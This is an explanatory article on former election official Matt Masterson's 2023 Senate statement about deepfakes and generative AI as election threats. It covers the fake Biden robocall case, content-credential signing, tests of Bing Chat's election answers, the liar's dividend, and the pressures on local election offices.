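# Matt Masterson on deepfakes and generative AI as threats to elections

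## Who Matt Masterson is and where he spoke about AI

Matt Masterson is an American lawyer and former election administrator who joined Microsoft in January 2022 and is its director of information integrity. In 2023, as software that could produce convincing images and voices became widely available, he spoke for the company about how such software might affect elections. His fullest account is a written statement to the US Senate dated 8 November 2023, about a year before the 2024 presidential election.

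### The terms, and how Americans run elections

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to an instruction. A deepfake is an image, recording or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. In *AI and democracy with Madeleine Daepp and Robert Osazuwa Ness*, a Microsoft Research podcast from December 2024, one of the speakers said the difference is purpose, because the maker of a deepfake wants to create a false record of events and have people believe it, while most users of generative AI do not.

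In February 2024, Microsoft and other technology companies signed an accord at the Munich Security Conference against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The accord's definition, as Just Security reproduces it, covers convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and others. It leaves out text, so a false notice about polling hours written with a chatbot would not count.

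A cheap fake is deceptive media made by simple means without advanced AI, such as a clip slowed until the speaker sounds drunk, or an old photograph with a new caption. An influence operation is an organised and usually concealed effort, often by a state, to sway opinion or trust in another country. Such operations can use deepfakes, cheap fakes or neither. One in 2020 needed only a mailing list and a false name. A group directed by Iran's Revolutionary Guard posed as the Proud Boys, an American far-right organisation, and emailed Florida residents the warning "vote for Trump or else!", according to testimony by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, to the Senate Intelligence Committee (Microsoft, 2024).

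The targets of such operations are widely spread because the states, rather than a national authority, run American elections. They do so through more than 10,000 local jurisdictions, according to Leadership Now Project's *2026 Election Threats*. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, regards this decentralisation as a form of resilience. It also means that rules differ from place to place, and chatbots can easily get them wrong. At a workshop in January 2024, Karen Brinson Bell, then North Carolina's election director, asked five chatbots about her state's practices, and several gave false answers, according to The Cipher Brief's *How 2024 battleground states are preparing for AI election threats*.

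Local offices have relied on federal agencies for help with security, and that help has shrunk. The Brennan Center reported in April 2026 that the administration had cut funding for the network that election officials and equipment vendors used to share security warnings across state lines. In its survey that month, 75 percent of local officials said their state or local governments had provided nothing extra to make up for federal cuts.

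### From voting machines to Microsoft

Masterson's first notable job was on the staff of the Ohio Secretary of State, the state's chief election officer. He oversaw the certification of voting systems there and helped develop online voter registration, according to the National Task Force on Election Crises' profile *Matthew Masterson*. From December 2014 to March 2018 he served on the Election Assistance Commission, a small bipartisan federal body that sets voluntary standards for voting equipment and distributes federal money to the states. He chaired it in 2017 and 2018. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles advocacy groups and is unsympathetic to him, credits him with designing the 2015 and 2017 updates to the federal guidelines on the functionality, security and accessibility of voting systems.

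He then worked on election security as senior cybersecurity adviser at CISA, the agency within the Department of Homeland Security that helps governments and operators of critical infrastructure defend their systems. After that he was a non-resident fellow at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms. At Microsoft he works in Democracy Forward, the company's programme for protecting elections, campaigns and the supply of news. His background is in equipment, registration and security rather than machine learning, so he is better qualified to describe what an election office has to cope with than to predict what an AI model will be able to do next year.

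Masterson's years in government and at Stanford have also drawn an accusation. In December 2024 the Foundation for Freedom Online, an advocacy group, published *How a Microsoft Hire Helped Create DHS's 'Disinformation Governance Board'*. According to WLS-AM, a Chicago radio station, the Foundation called him a "deep state alum of the censorship industrial complex" and pointed to Stanford's part in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about the 2020 vote and which the Foundation accuses of working to censor them. In June 2023 a Republican-led House subcommittee had already accused CISA of colluding with technology companies to censor Americans before the 2020 election. Masterson has made no known public reply, but his former institutions have answered in part. Alex Stamos, who directed the Stanford group, played down DHS's role in the partnership when House investigators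 questioned him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Stanford researcher minimized DHS role for 2020 election 'censorship' group*. DHS insisted that it founded the governance board to protect free speech and privacy in its work on disinformation, ADN America reported. The board was an internal advisory body that DHS suspended after three weeks, according to Free Speech Project's *Government disinformation board succumbs to disinformation*. It dates from April 2022, when Masterson was already at Microsoft, so any part he had in designing it came from outside the department or from his earlier work there. The dispute is over who should judge what counts as misinformation, which has little bearing on whether his forecasts about AI were right, but it helps explain why some Americans would distrust a list of "authoritative" sources from him or his employer.

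### The public record

Almost all of Masterson's known public remarks about AI and elections date from an eleven-week period in 2023. On 24 August he spoke in a session on the promise and peril of AI at the annual conference of the Online News Association, a body for digital journalists, in Philadelphia. Paul Cheung of the Center for Public Integrity moderated, and the other speakers were Liz Danzico, a Microsoft vice president, and Dalia Hashim of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that writes guidance for the industry. The Online News Association's *Opening Remarks and Featured Session* lists misinformation among the topics, along with ChatGPT, newsroom workflow and jobs. The association requires registration to view the session and has posted no transcript on its public page.

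His speaker's page at the Online News Association lists him at a by-invitation breakfast roundtable on AI innovation the next morning. On 11 September he, Danzico and Evan Young of Nota, a company that makes AI tools for publishers, repeated the roundtable online. Online News Association's *A Roundtable Discussion on the Latest in AI Innovation* (2023) describes a sponsored event for editors, reporters and sales staff who wanted to work faster or find new revenue. The description doesn't mention elections, and there is no published transcript of this event either.

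Press coverage does not fill the gap. Reynolds Journalism Institute's *AI takes ONA23 by storm* (2023) reported on the conference without quoting Masterson. It described the general tone, with Microsoft and Google, rivals in AI-driven search, both presenting the technology as an easy way to save time. Masterson may well have talked about deepfakes in Philadelphia, but that possibility cannot support an argument.

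The Senate forum of 8 November left a much fuller record. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had decided that ordinary committee hearings were too slow for AI and convened nine private meetings called the AI Insight Forums. The fifth was on elections and democracy. The U.S. Senate working group behind the series later said it wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom met, with senators moderating. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) divided the morning into an hour on AI's risks and an hour on what it could do for democratic institutions. He said the danger was already real and pointed to deepfakes in Slovakia's election a few weeks earlier.

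*US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists Masterson among eighteen named participants. Adobe, Google and Facebook also sent people. Michigan's secretary of state, Utah's lieutenant governor and the director of the national association of state election directors represented election administration. The rest were civil rights advocates, think-tank researchers from Brookings to the Heritage Foundation, and a few veterans of the field, including Stamos and Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of Homeland Security. The group thus included people from several fields in which Masterson had worked earlier.

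They disagreed about how much was new. Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law said two activists had made 85,000 robocalls in 2020, largely to Black Americans, to scare them out of voting by mail. He told Miller that with AI, the same men could have picked their targets more precisely and cloned the voice of someone their listeners trusted. He wanted a law requiring AI tools to be tested before and after release. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that the wrong was the intimidation itself, whatever tool was used, and that existing law already covered much of it.

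It is unknown which side, if either, Masterson took in the room. Washington Examiner's *Schumer artificial intelligence forums address elections and privacy* names him as a speaker but quotes only others. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) summarized the morning in general terms, citing serious risks, real opportunities and a need for speed, without attributing any point to a speaker. The only record of Masterson's part is the text he submitted, *Protecting Elections and Safeguarding Democracy in the Age of AI* (2023), which covers altered images and video, the accuracy of voting information, and cybersecurity.

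No interview, panel or press quotation of his on AI from 2024 has come to light. Election Verification Network's *Bridging Rough Waters* (2024), the agenda for the group's March conference in Washington, does not name him. Its AI panel consisted of Katie Harbath, Tim Harper and Gowri Ramachandran, with Eddie Perez as moderator. The conference was still a likely venue for him, since it brought together officials, researchers and voting-technology specialists, Microsoft Research paid for a lunch, and one of Microsoft Research's staff chaired the organising committee.

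Other people spoke for Microsoft that year. In the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Emerging Technology, AI, and Elections* (2024), the chairman of Masterson's old commission interviewed Ginny Badanes, the head of Democracy Forward, to give election officials a Microsoft view of AI. Badanes also signed the company's posts on deepfakes and the party conventions in July 2024 and on the midterms in September 2026. Smith testified to the Senate. Clint Watts, who runs the Threat Analysis Center (MTAC), Microsoft's unit for tracking state influence operations, told a summit in September 2024 that Russian operators had tried deepfakes and gone back to small manipulations of video, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. These colleagues had months of evidence that Masterson lacked in November 2023, and their conclusions should not be taken as his. Masterson appears again in August 2025, in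 *AI for Elections Accelerator* by Masterson and Chumley (2025), a set of slides for the country's secretaries of state on how their offices might use AI themselves.

### A company's representative

In his Senate statement, Masterson writes on behalf of Microsoft, using "we" throughout and presenting the company's recommendations. The day before the forum, Microsoft announced commitments to protect politicians from deepfakes and to favour authoritative election information in its Bing search engine. It also endorsed a bill led by Senator Amy Klobuchar to ban materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates in political advertisements. Miller notes the usual criticism of such pledges, that they help technology companies avoid regulation. After the meeting, Klobuchar welcomed the new promises and added that "we can't just rely on voluntary steps."

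Microsoft offered the public a chatbot, Bing Chat, and an image generator, Bing Image Creator, so it had a reason to present the dangers of generative AI as manageable. It also sold security software, which gave it a reason to keep drawing attention to the threat. The statement mentions Security Copilot, then in preview, along with a free protection service for campaigns and election authorities and discounted office software for campaigns. Microsoft belongs to the coalition that produced the technical standard Masterson recommends for marking authentic media.

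Microsoft's interest shapes what Masterson says, but it doesn't make the claims false. The company builds image generators and knows how easy they have become to use, and Masterson has certified voting equipment and knows how an election office works. In one passage, for example, he warns that some AI tools may accidentally give voters wrong information because they don't draw on recent sources. North Carolina's election director found two months later that the warning was sound. In the next paragraph, he explains that Microsoft's Bing Chat bases its answers on search results and shows users the sources.

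## Cheap synthetic media and the remedies Masterson proposed

Masterson opens his Senate statement with precedents. Lincoln had the telegraph, Roosevelt had radio, television shaped the Kennedy and Nixon debates, and social media figured in the 2008 campaign, so new technology in an election year is nothing unusual. He then argues that generative AI puts an old kind of deception within reach of more people. The argument has four steps:

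1. People have been able to alter photographs and edit video deceptively for as long as photographs and video have existed.
2. Doing it convincingly used to take skill.
3. Image generators and face-swapping programs are now widely available, and a user no longer needs "a background in photoshop or a computer science degree".
4. More people can therefore fake a candidate's likeness and mislead voters.

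The premises were easy to defend in 2023, and others in the field held much the same view. In *Navigating Election Facts in the AI Era*, a 2024 podcast from Campaign Legal Center, the group's director, Adav Noti, said that doctored images and video had long existed and that AI made realistic fakes easier, cheaper and faster to produce.

The conclusion covers only how many people can make a fake, not how many would bother, how many voters would see the result or whether those voters would believe it. Masterson introduces the threat in the context of foreign influence operations, but a state intelligence service could already pay people who knew Photoshop. Easier tools matter most to people who lacked both skill and staff, such as a consultant working alone.

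The second of Masterson's three areas, after deepfakes of candidates, is voting information. He separates deliberate lies about when, where and how to vote from unintended chatbot errors, though either can cause a voter to miss a deadline. He recommends exposing deliberate foreign campaigns, as governments and companies did when they publicised Russia's plans and propaganda themes around the time of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. He believes this limited their effect, but gives no measurement.

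The third area is cybersecurity, where Masterson is mostly optimistic. He describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Microsoft found inside American critical infrastructure. He also describes how Microsoft used AI to detect and block malware that Russia aimed at a Ukrainian shipping company. He gives one sentence to the possibility that attackers will also use AI to write better phishing emails or malware.

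### The Biden robocall

Masterson writes about photographs and video but never mentions audio. The omission is odd, because a fake recording had circulated before the Slovak election that Schumer mentioned at the forum. Ten weeks after the forum, on 21 January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got phone calls in which a voice that sounded like President Biden's told them to skip the Democratic primary two days later and save their vote for November.

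The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, reconstructed the scheme from emails, payment records and an interview. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script, included Biden's favorite word "malarkey", and emailed it to an acquaintance, Paul Carpenter, at 8:57 on a Saturday morning. Carpenter used software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150. By the next evening, a calling firm had placed 9,581 calls. Carpenter said in the Washington Examiner's *New Orleans magician claims rival Democratic campaign asked him to make fake Biden robocalls* that the audio had taken him less than 20 minutes and cost $1.

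The case fits Masterson's third premise almost exactly, since a street magician produced a president's voice in a morning. But cheap synthesis saved Kramer little more than the cost of an impressionist, because the rest of the operation took professional skill. He claimed to have worked on campaigns in 38 states. He had a list of likely Democratic voters and knew which firm would call them. He wanted a New Hampshire number on the caller ID because people there would be more likely to pick up, and he found one in federal election filings. It belonged to a former chair of the state party who was helping to run the write-in campaign for Biden.

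Masterson left out audio, for which his argument was, if anything, stronger. Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* described 2024 tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British-American non-profit, which tried six voice-cloning tools on eight politicians. ElevenLabs blocked the American and British voices but produced the continental European ones. The other five tools cloned every voice, in some cases after the researchers got round a rule that the speaker must first read out a set statement. The group's head of research said image generators had more safeguards, and a separate NPR experiment found that software had more trouble detecting fake audio. The remedies in the Senate statement would not have helped much in New Hampshire, because someone listening to a phone call has no file to inspect.

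On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that existing restrictions on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also apply to AI-generated voices. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), a law firm's alert, pointed out that such calls remain legal subject to a range of restrictions, although many headlines called the ruling a ban. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, an offence that does not depend on what the caller says. An FCC lawyer told CyberScoop that the agency had counted 3,000 spoofed calls at $1,000 each and doubled the total because the conduct was egregious. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, settled for $1 million.

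New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with felony voter suppression and with impersonating a candidate, a misdemeanour (New Hampshire Department of Justice, *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls*, 2024). By the time of the trial he faced eleven counts of each, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 (NHPR, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). Kramer admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had meant them as a warning about AI. His lawyers relied on the facts that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, Biden was not on the ballot, and the recording never gave Biden's name (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Associated Press). The verdict is therefore weak evidence about how a jury would treat a deepfake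 in an ordinary election.

In November 2025, a federal judge in a civil suit ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred him from doing the same thing anywhere in the country, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The judge ruled by default because Kramer had never appeared in court. Kramer says he will not pay the voters or the FCC.

### Signing what is genuine

Masterson's first remedy is a common standard that campaigns can use to mark their own pictures and videos. He recommends the one from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe and Microsoft. The marks are called Content Credentials. Masterson describes them as a digital watermark, but a watermark is hidden in the picture or sound itself, whereas Content Credentials are signed data attached to the file and can be lost when people copy it.

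An explainer by C2PA sets out the process. For a campaign video it works roughly like this:

1. The campaign's camera app or editing program records facts about the video, such as when it was made, what edits it went through and whether AI was used.
2. The program computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file's contents. Changing even one frame produces a different hash.
3. The program bundles the facts and the hash into a "manifest" and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds.
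4. The program embeds the manifest in the video, and the campaign posts it.
5. A viewer's software computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It then checks the signature with a public key that matches the private one, and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. If everything agrees, the viewer sees a badge.

The fifth step depends on someone vouching for the signer. Organisations called certificate authorities do this by issuing certificates that tie a public key to its owner. Secure websites have used the same system for decades (C2PA, 2025).

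A successful check proves that the file has not changed since a particular signer signed it, but not that the contents are true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these methods, that viewers have as much reason to believe the content as they have to believe the signer.

Suppose a Senate candidate's campaign signs every video it releases. A week before the vote, a forger posts a clip in which the candidate seems to withdraw from the race. The clip has no signature because the forger can't produce the campaign's. Masterson hoped that marking authentic media would let people "reject that which is not", but a viewer can't tell from a missing signature alone that a clip is forged. It could also be a real campaign video that lost its signature when someone uploaded it, or a bystander's recording of a real event on a phone that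 doesn't sign videos.

A missing signature is stronger evidence of forgery when more genuine clips still have theirs on arrival. Suppose 1,000 genuine clips of the candidate and 10 forgeries are in circulation. If 5 percent of the genuine clips arrive signed, 950 genuine clips and 10 forgeries arrive unsigned, so an unsigned clip has about a 1 percent chance of being forged, practically the same as before the viewer checked. If 99 percent of the genuine clips arrive signed, only 10 of them lack a signature, and the chance rises to 50 percent. These figures are invented, but in general, finding no signature multiplies the odds of forgery by 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of genuine clips that arrive signed.

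*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) also argues that viewers could treat missing credentials as suspicious only if people attached credentials to all content, both real and synthetic. C2PA itself answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials.

Signing is much better at confirming that a video came from a campaign than at exposing one that didn't. A reporter who doubts the withdrawal clip can look for a signed copy from the campaign, and if someone alters a signed video, the hash will no longer match. Signing helps least with supposed leaks. No campaign would sign a guest's recording of an embarrassing remark at a fundraiser, so a real recording would lack a signature just as a fake would, which helps a candidate who wants to deny it.

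### Stripped credentials and adoption in 2026

Microsoft announced a signing service for campaigns the day before the forum. Smith and Hutson (2023), in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*, wrote that the credentials would stay with the content, "creating a permanent record and context wherever it's published". But screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file remove the record, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

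C2PA accepts that people can remove the data and offers a backup. A program can add an invisible watermark to the picture, which other software can use to find a copy of the manifest stored online. Young and colleagues favour this pairing. They modelled 60 combinations of signed data, watermarks and fingerprints (a way of matching a file to a known copy), but only 20 gave high-confidence authentication, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. They also warn of "reversal" attacks, in which someone manipulates the signals so that a genuine picture appears synthetic. This account comes from Microsoft, which helped found the coalition, and is far more guarded than the one the company gave in 2023.

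By 2026 the standard had wide support among companies that make tools. Leica released the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023, Adobe has built them into its editing software, and image generators attach them to their output. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, notes that Google, Meta and Amazon take part in the coalition. But browsers and platforms are still adding ways for viewers to check credentials. A voluntary mark that most uploads remove is unlikely to reach many voters, though "low adoption" is a judgement, because there appears to be no published count of how much online media carries credentials.

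It is just as hard to establish how many campaigns used the tools. When Microsoft announced its tool, Insurance Journal said it was unclear how many politicians would take up the offer, and no figure seems to have been published since. In April 2024, Microsoft announced in *Expanding our Content Integrity tools to support global elections* that it was opening a trial version to European parties and newsrooms. By then the tools covered audio, and Microsoft acknowledged that credentials alone were not a complete solution to deepfakes.

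### Labels and legal recourse

Masterson's second remedy is for companies that provide image generators to disclose where their images come from. He says Microsoft does so by attaching Content Credentials to every picture from Bing Image Creator. Such labels are useful for people who don't want to deceive, but a forger can strip the label or choose a generator that doesn't add one. Microsoft's *AI literacy for voters*, a guide for the 2026 midterms, tells readers to look for labels but to remember that some AI-generated content will not have them.

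The third remedy would give candidates recourse when someone maliciously fakes their likeness to deceive the public. Masterson gives it one sentence and doesn't say which court should hear the complaint or what the penalty should be. Klobuchar's bill on political advertisements, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, was more specific. Its ban had exceptions for parody, satire and newsrooms, as Smith and Hutson noted when they endorsed it for Microsoft. Klobuchar introduced the bill that September with another Democrat, Chris Coons, and two Republicans, Susan Collins and Josh Hawley.

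Congress did not pass the bill before the 2024 election, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. But more than a dozen states passed laws on deceptive election media in 2024, in addition to five that already had them, according to Campaign Legal Center. Those laws later came under federal pressure. By December 2025, President Trump was considering ways to make states stop regulating AI, and 36 state attorneys general had written to Congress to oppose overriding their laws, according to Insurance Journal.

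The New Hampshire case gives some idea of how well recourse works. The FCC and the federal court acted against Kramer without the new statute, which supports Huddleston's argument at the forum that existing law already covered much of the problem. The people who won damages were voters, whom Masterson's third remedy does not cover. Kramer was still refusing to pay two years after the calls.

### Bing Chat's answers about elections

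For voting information, Masterson relies largely on Bing Chat's links to its sources, which voters can open and check, and on outside ratings of how trustworthy those sources are. By the time he submitted this proposal, two European non-profits were testing the chatbot on real elections and had published some of their results.

The full study, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics' *Generative AI and elections* (2023), covered the Swiss federal election and the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse, all in October 2023. With help from political scientists and journalists, the researchers wrote questions that a voter might ask about candidates, polls and how to vote. From late August to early October, they used automated browsers with Swiss and German internet addresses to put the questions to Bing Chat on its default setting. They collected 5,759 answers and classified 1,374 of them by hand.

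| Language of the question | Answers | Accurate | Evasive | With factual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% |

An ordinary voter would not have encountered the same 31 percent error rate. The researchers repeated some questions dozens of times, blocked access cut their sample short, and a single person classified many of the answers. Americans asking in English might have seen fewer errors than the average. The figures also do not apply to today's chatbots, because Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, a model from early 2023.

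The kinds of error undermine Masterson's assurance more than the error rate does. Bing Chat often cited a reliable source but misreported its contents. On 12 September, for example, it put the Freie Wähler, a Bavarian party, at 4 percent in the polls, when forecasts that day ranged from 12 to 17 percent, according to AlgorithmWatch. It named a retired politician as his party's lead candidate in Hesse. It also accused a Swiss member of parliament, without basis, of taking money from a lobby group to promote cannabis legalisation. The answers did not improve as the elections approached and more information became available. A visible link lets careful voters catch such mistakes, but it also makes a false answer seem as reliable as the broadcaster or government website it cites, which had the facts right.

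The researchers took their early findings to Microsoft's German office at the start of October. The company replied that it had significantly improved the system, which now based its answers on top search results, and had corrected some of the examples. It also recommended a stricter "Precise" setting for sensitive topics but left the default unchanged. At the Senate forum in November, Masterson gave a similar assurance about search results. He did not mention the tests, and it is unclear whether he knew of them.

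When the researchers tried again, Bing Chat reported Bavarian polls more accurately and refused to recommend channels on the messaging app Telegram, where it had earlier pointed users to extremist ones. But it still mixed up Swiss candidates and their cantons, and it invented a corruption story about a politician in two of three attempts. Salvatore Romano of AI Forensics said in the study's press release, AlgorithmWatch's *Microsoft's Bing Chat*, that flagging AI content made by others was not enough when the company's own tools produced false information. His criticism also applies to the Senate statement, which offers Bing Chat as an answer to accidental errors.

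Microsoft's advice has since become more cautious. In its 2026 guide, Microsoft tells voters to treat an AI answer as a starting point, confirm deadlines and polling places with their election office, and open the cited source to check whether it supports the claim.

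## False denials, public doubt and the burden on election officials

A politician caught on tape can falsely claim that the recording is a deepfake. Because people know that convincing fakes exist, they find such a denial easier to believe. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the liar's dividend.

Suppose a waiter films a candidate insulting veterans at a private dinner. The candidate says the video is AI-generated, and some voters give him the benefit of the doubt. The video is real, so no deepfake has fooled these voters. They may trust the news as much as before and doubt only this video.

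Masterson does not use the term "liar's dividend" in his Senate statement and is not known to have used it elsewhere. In the closest passage, he warns that generative AI could help foreign states mislead voters and create "doubt and distrust about the process or those who run it". He is describing people who lose faith in elections because of false claims they have heard. He does not discuss politicians who deny something true, although Chesney and Citron had described that problem by 2019.

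### Five experiments on false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran the first experiments on whether such denials work. They surveyed 15,287 American adults in five online studies between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant watched a video or read a transcript about a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something offensive or embarrassing. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer active to avoid influencing a real election.

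In four of the surveys, the researchers then showed some participants no reply from the politician and others an invented one. In it, he dismissed the story as false or a deepfake, claiming either that nobody can know what is true these days or that opponents were out to get him. Participants rated whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the answers into one score. For the two surveys that used both text and video, the table shows gains in support compared with staying silent. The gains are in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers varied.

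| Survey | Form of the scandal | "Nobody can know what is true" | Blaming opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Text | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| November 2022 | Text | +0.24 | +0.21 |
| February 2021 | Video | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| November 2022 | Video | No clear effect | +0.14 |

In the 2021 survey, 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no reply said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read a false denial. On average, even people from the other party shifted, but only from strong opposition to ordinary opposition.

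Denying a video mostly failed, and Schiff and colleagues could not explain the one exception, in November 2022. By then only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent, but the midterms had also just taken place and the participants came from a different survey platform. Denials of text and video also differed, because it is easier to say that a written story is untrue than to claim that somebody went to the trouble of making a deepfake.

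In another of the surveys, conducted in October 2021, 2,996 people read about a scandal and then saw an apology, a flat denial or a claim of misinformation. Claiming misinformation earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising, but only 0.06 more than a flat denial, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Politicians may therefore be gaining mostly from denial itself, as they did before deepfakes, and not from the existence of fakes. But talk of fakes may also have made flat denials more effective, which the survey could not test.

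False denials did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, although few participants trusted it to begin with. Their effect on belief in the scandal was mixed. Only the last survey, which asked whether the politician "really said" the words, showed a clear drop in belief, from 44 percent after silence to about 36 percent after a false denial.

Participants saw one denial that nobody contradicted, but in a real campaign reporters and opponents would answer. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) write in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* that fact-checking may remove the gain entirely, though they describe their evidence for this as limited. All five surveys also predate the video generators the public uses now, so the reassuring result for video is the most likely to be out of date.

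### Denials of real footage, and what a signature could do

In December 2023, Donald Trump wrote that the Lincoln Project, a group of moderate Republicans who oppose him, was using AI in a television advertisement to make him look bad. The advertisement showed him struggling to pronounce "anonymous" and calling the Californian town of Paradise "Pleasure", both in 2018. His denial was easy to refute because, as Press Herald reported, the press had covered both incidents at the time and many people had witnessed them.

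A leaked recording is much harder to verify when there were no witnesses. In April 2023, a 26-second clip appeared in which a politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu seemed to accuse his own party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. He called it "machine generated", and experts were unsure whether it was real. He may have been telling the truth, but if he was lying, the experts' uncertainty was enough to keep his denial plausible.

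In 2026, Alex Pretti died in an encounter with immigration officers in Minneapolis. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab for Data Integrity told The American Prospect that April that people had dismissed genuine videos of Pretti's earlier confrontation with officers as fake. The article does not attribute the dismissals to any politician, so the case is better evidence of public doubt than of a particular liar benefiting from that doubt.

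Masterson's main remedy, Content Credentials, would have done little in any of these cases. Campaigns decide what to sign, so the candidate at the dinner would leave the waiter's video unsigned.

A signature from the waiter's phone would be more useful because it would show that nobody had altered the file after the phone recorded it. The candidate could still claim that the waiter had filmed a screen playing a deepfake, but he would need a more elaborate story. Video signatures would not help with scandals that reached voters only as text, where Schiff and colleagues found the most consistent liar's dividend. In those cases, voters depend on witnesses and on reporters who check the denial as carefully as the original story.

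Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The American Prospect that campaigns should invest heavily in marking their authentic videos and images, both to reassure voters about where the material came from and to protect candidates from deepfakes. Signing can help with both goals.

### What Masterson wrote about officials after 2020

Masterson had studied distrust of the people who run elections well before he worked on AI. *ZeroTrust* (Masterson, Zaheer and colleagues, 2021) drew on months of interviews with election officials of both parties. It reported that people had combined harmless glitches and quickly corrected mistakes into stories of fraud, and that believers in these stories had threatened officials and their families. Foreign states had also tried to damage confidence in the vote, but the paper concluded that Americans had done the most to damage it.

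In *Testimony of Matthew Masterson* (2021), Masterson made the same case in his own name to the Senate Rules Committee, which Klobuchar chaired. He told the senators that a county clerk could not be expected to watch social media for falsehoods, analyse them and answer each one. He also said that officials who fear for their safety because of threats spend less time among voters and answer fewer of their questions, so voters trust them less.

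In February 2022 Masterson co-wrote *State and Local Solutions Are Integral to Protect Election Officials and Democracy* for Just Security. The article begins with Tina Barton, a Republican city clerk in Michigan who defended the 2020 result and received death threats against herself and her family. It cites a survey in which one in three election officials felt unsafe at work. It recommends that states keep officials' home addresses confidential, set up task forces to investigate threats, and consider letting officials sue the people who make them.

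In his 2023 Senate statement, Masterson writes mainly about foreign states and cybercriminals, and does not mention the threats to officials or the part Americans played in 2020. The change in emphasis may be because he was by then writing for a company whose threat centre tracks foreign governments.

Masterson was later accused of helping to create the Disinformation Governance Board at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Six months before the department announced the board, he and his colleagues suggested in the Stanford paper that CISA house a "center of excellence" on false information. They added that it might not be appropriate for government to dictate what speech social media companies should allow. The proposal shows that he publicly favoured a federal role in work on false information, but not that he designed the board.

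The paper called auditable paper ballots the most important security improvement of 2020. About 95 percent of votes that year were on paper, up from just over 85 percent in 2016, and officials in Georgia could check the result by hand. With a hand count, officials can respond to a deepfake of election workers stuffing ballot boxes without having to prove that the video is fake. But counting takes time, and the video may have spread widely before they finish.

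### Why a county office is hard to defend

In 2022 a manipulated video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to lay down their weapons. *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats* (Harris, Norden and colleagues, 2024) says people quickly exposed it, partly because he was famous and the order was so unlike him. But few voters know how their county clerk talks, or enough about election procedure to notice that an instruction makes no sense. A forger can clone a clerk's voice from a few minutes of audio from an old council meeting, and a reporter checking the clip may have little other genuine speech to compare it with.

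A fake of a presidential candidate attracts the national press, but local journalists may lack the means to check a fake about a mayor's race, "when those local journalists exist at all", as Josh Lawson of the Aspen Institute said in Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble*.

The office then has to defend itself, often within hours. Kathy Sullivan, whose number appeared on the caller ID of the fake Biden robocalls, said in CyberScoop's *Training days* that she believed her quick warnings to state officials, police and the press had done much to limit the calls' effect. She was a former state party chair and knew whom to call, while some local election offices do not even have their own IT staff. Harris and colleagues advise officials to rehearse until they can update their website and every social media account in under 30 minutes.

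### Rehearsals in Arizona and five other states

Arizona held such a rehearsal on 15 and 16 December 2023. Officials from 14 of the state's 15 counties attended, along with police, emergency managers and federal staff. Microsoft was among the companies present, though nothing indicates that Masterson was there. Most participants worked in teams of eight to ten, and each team's budget was too small to buy every protection. A team that paid for training against phishing did not face the phishing attack.

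The event opened with a deepfake video of the secretary of state, Adrian Fontes. CyberScoop reported that the audience needed considerable prompting to realise it was fake. Later, a cloned voice from Fontes's office asked officials for the passwords to their voter registration databases. Another fake recording told them to keep polling places open because of a nonexistent court order. The organisers made these fakes with free or inexpensive tools that required no special skill.

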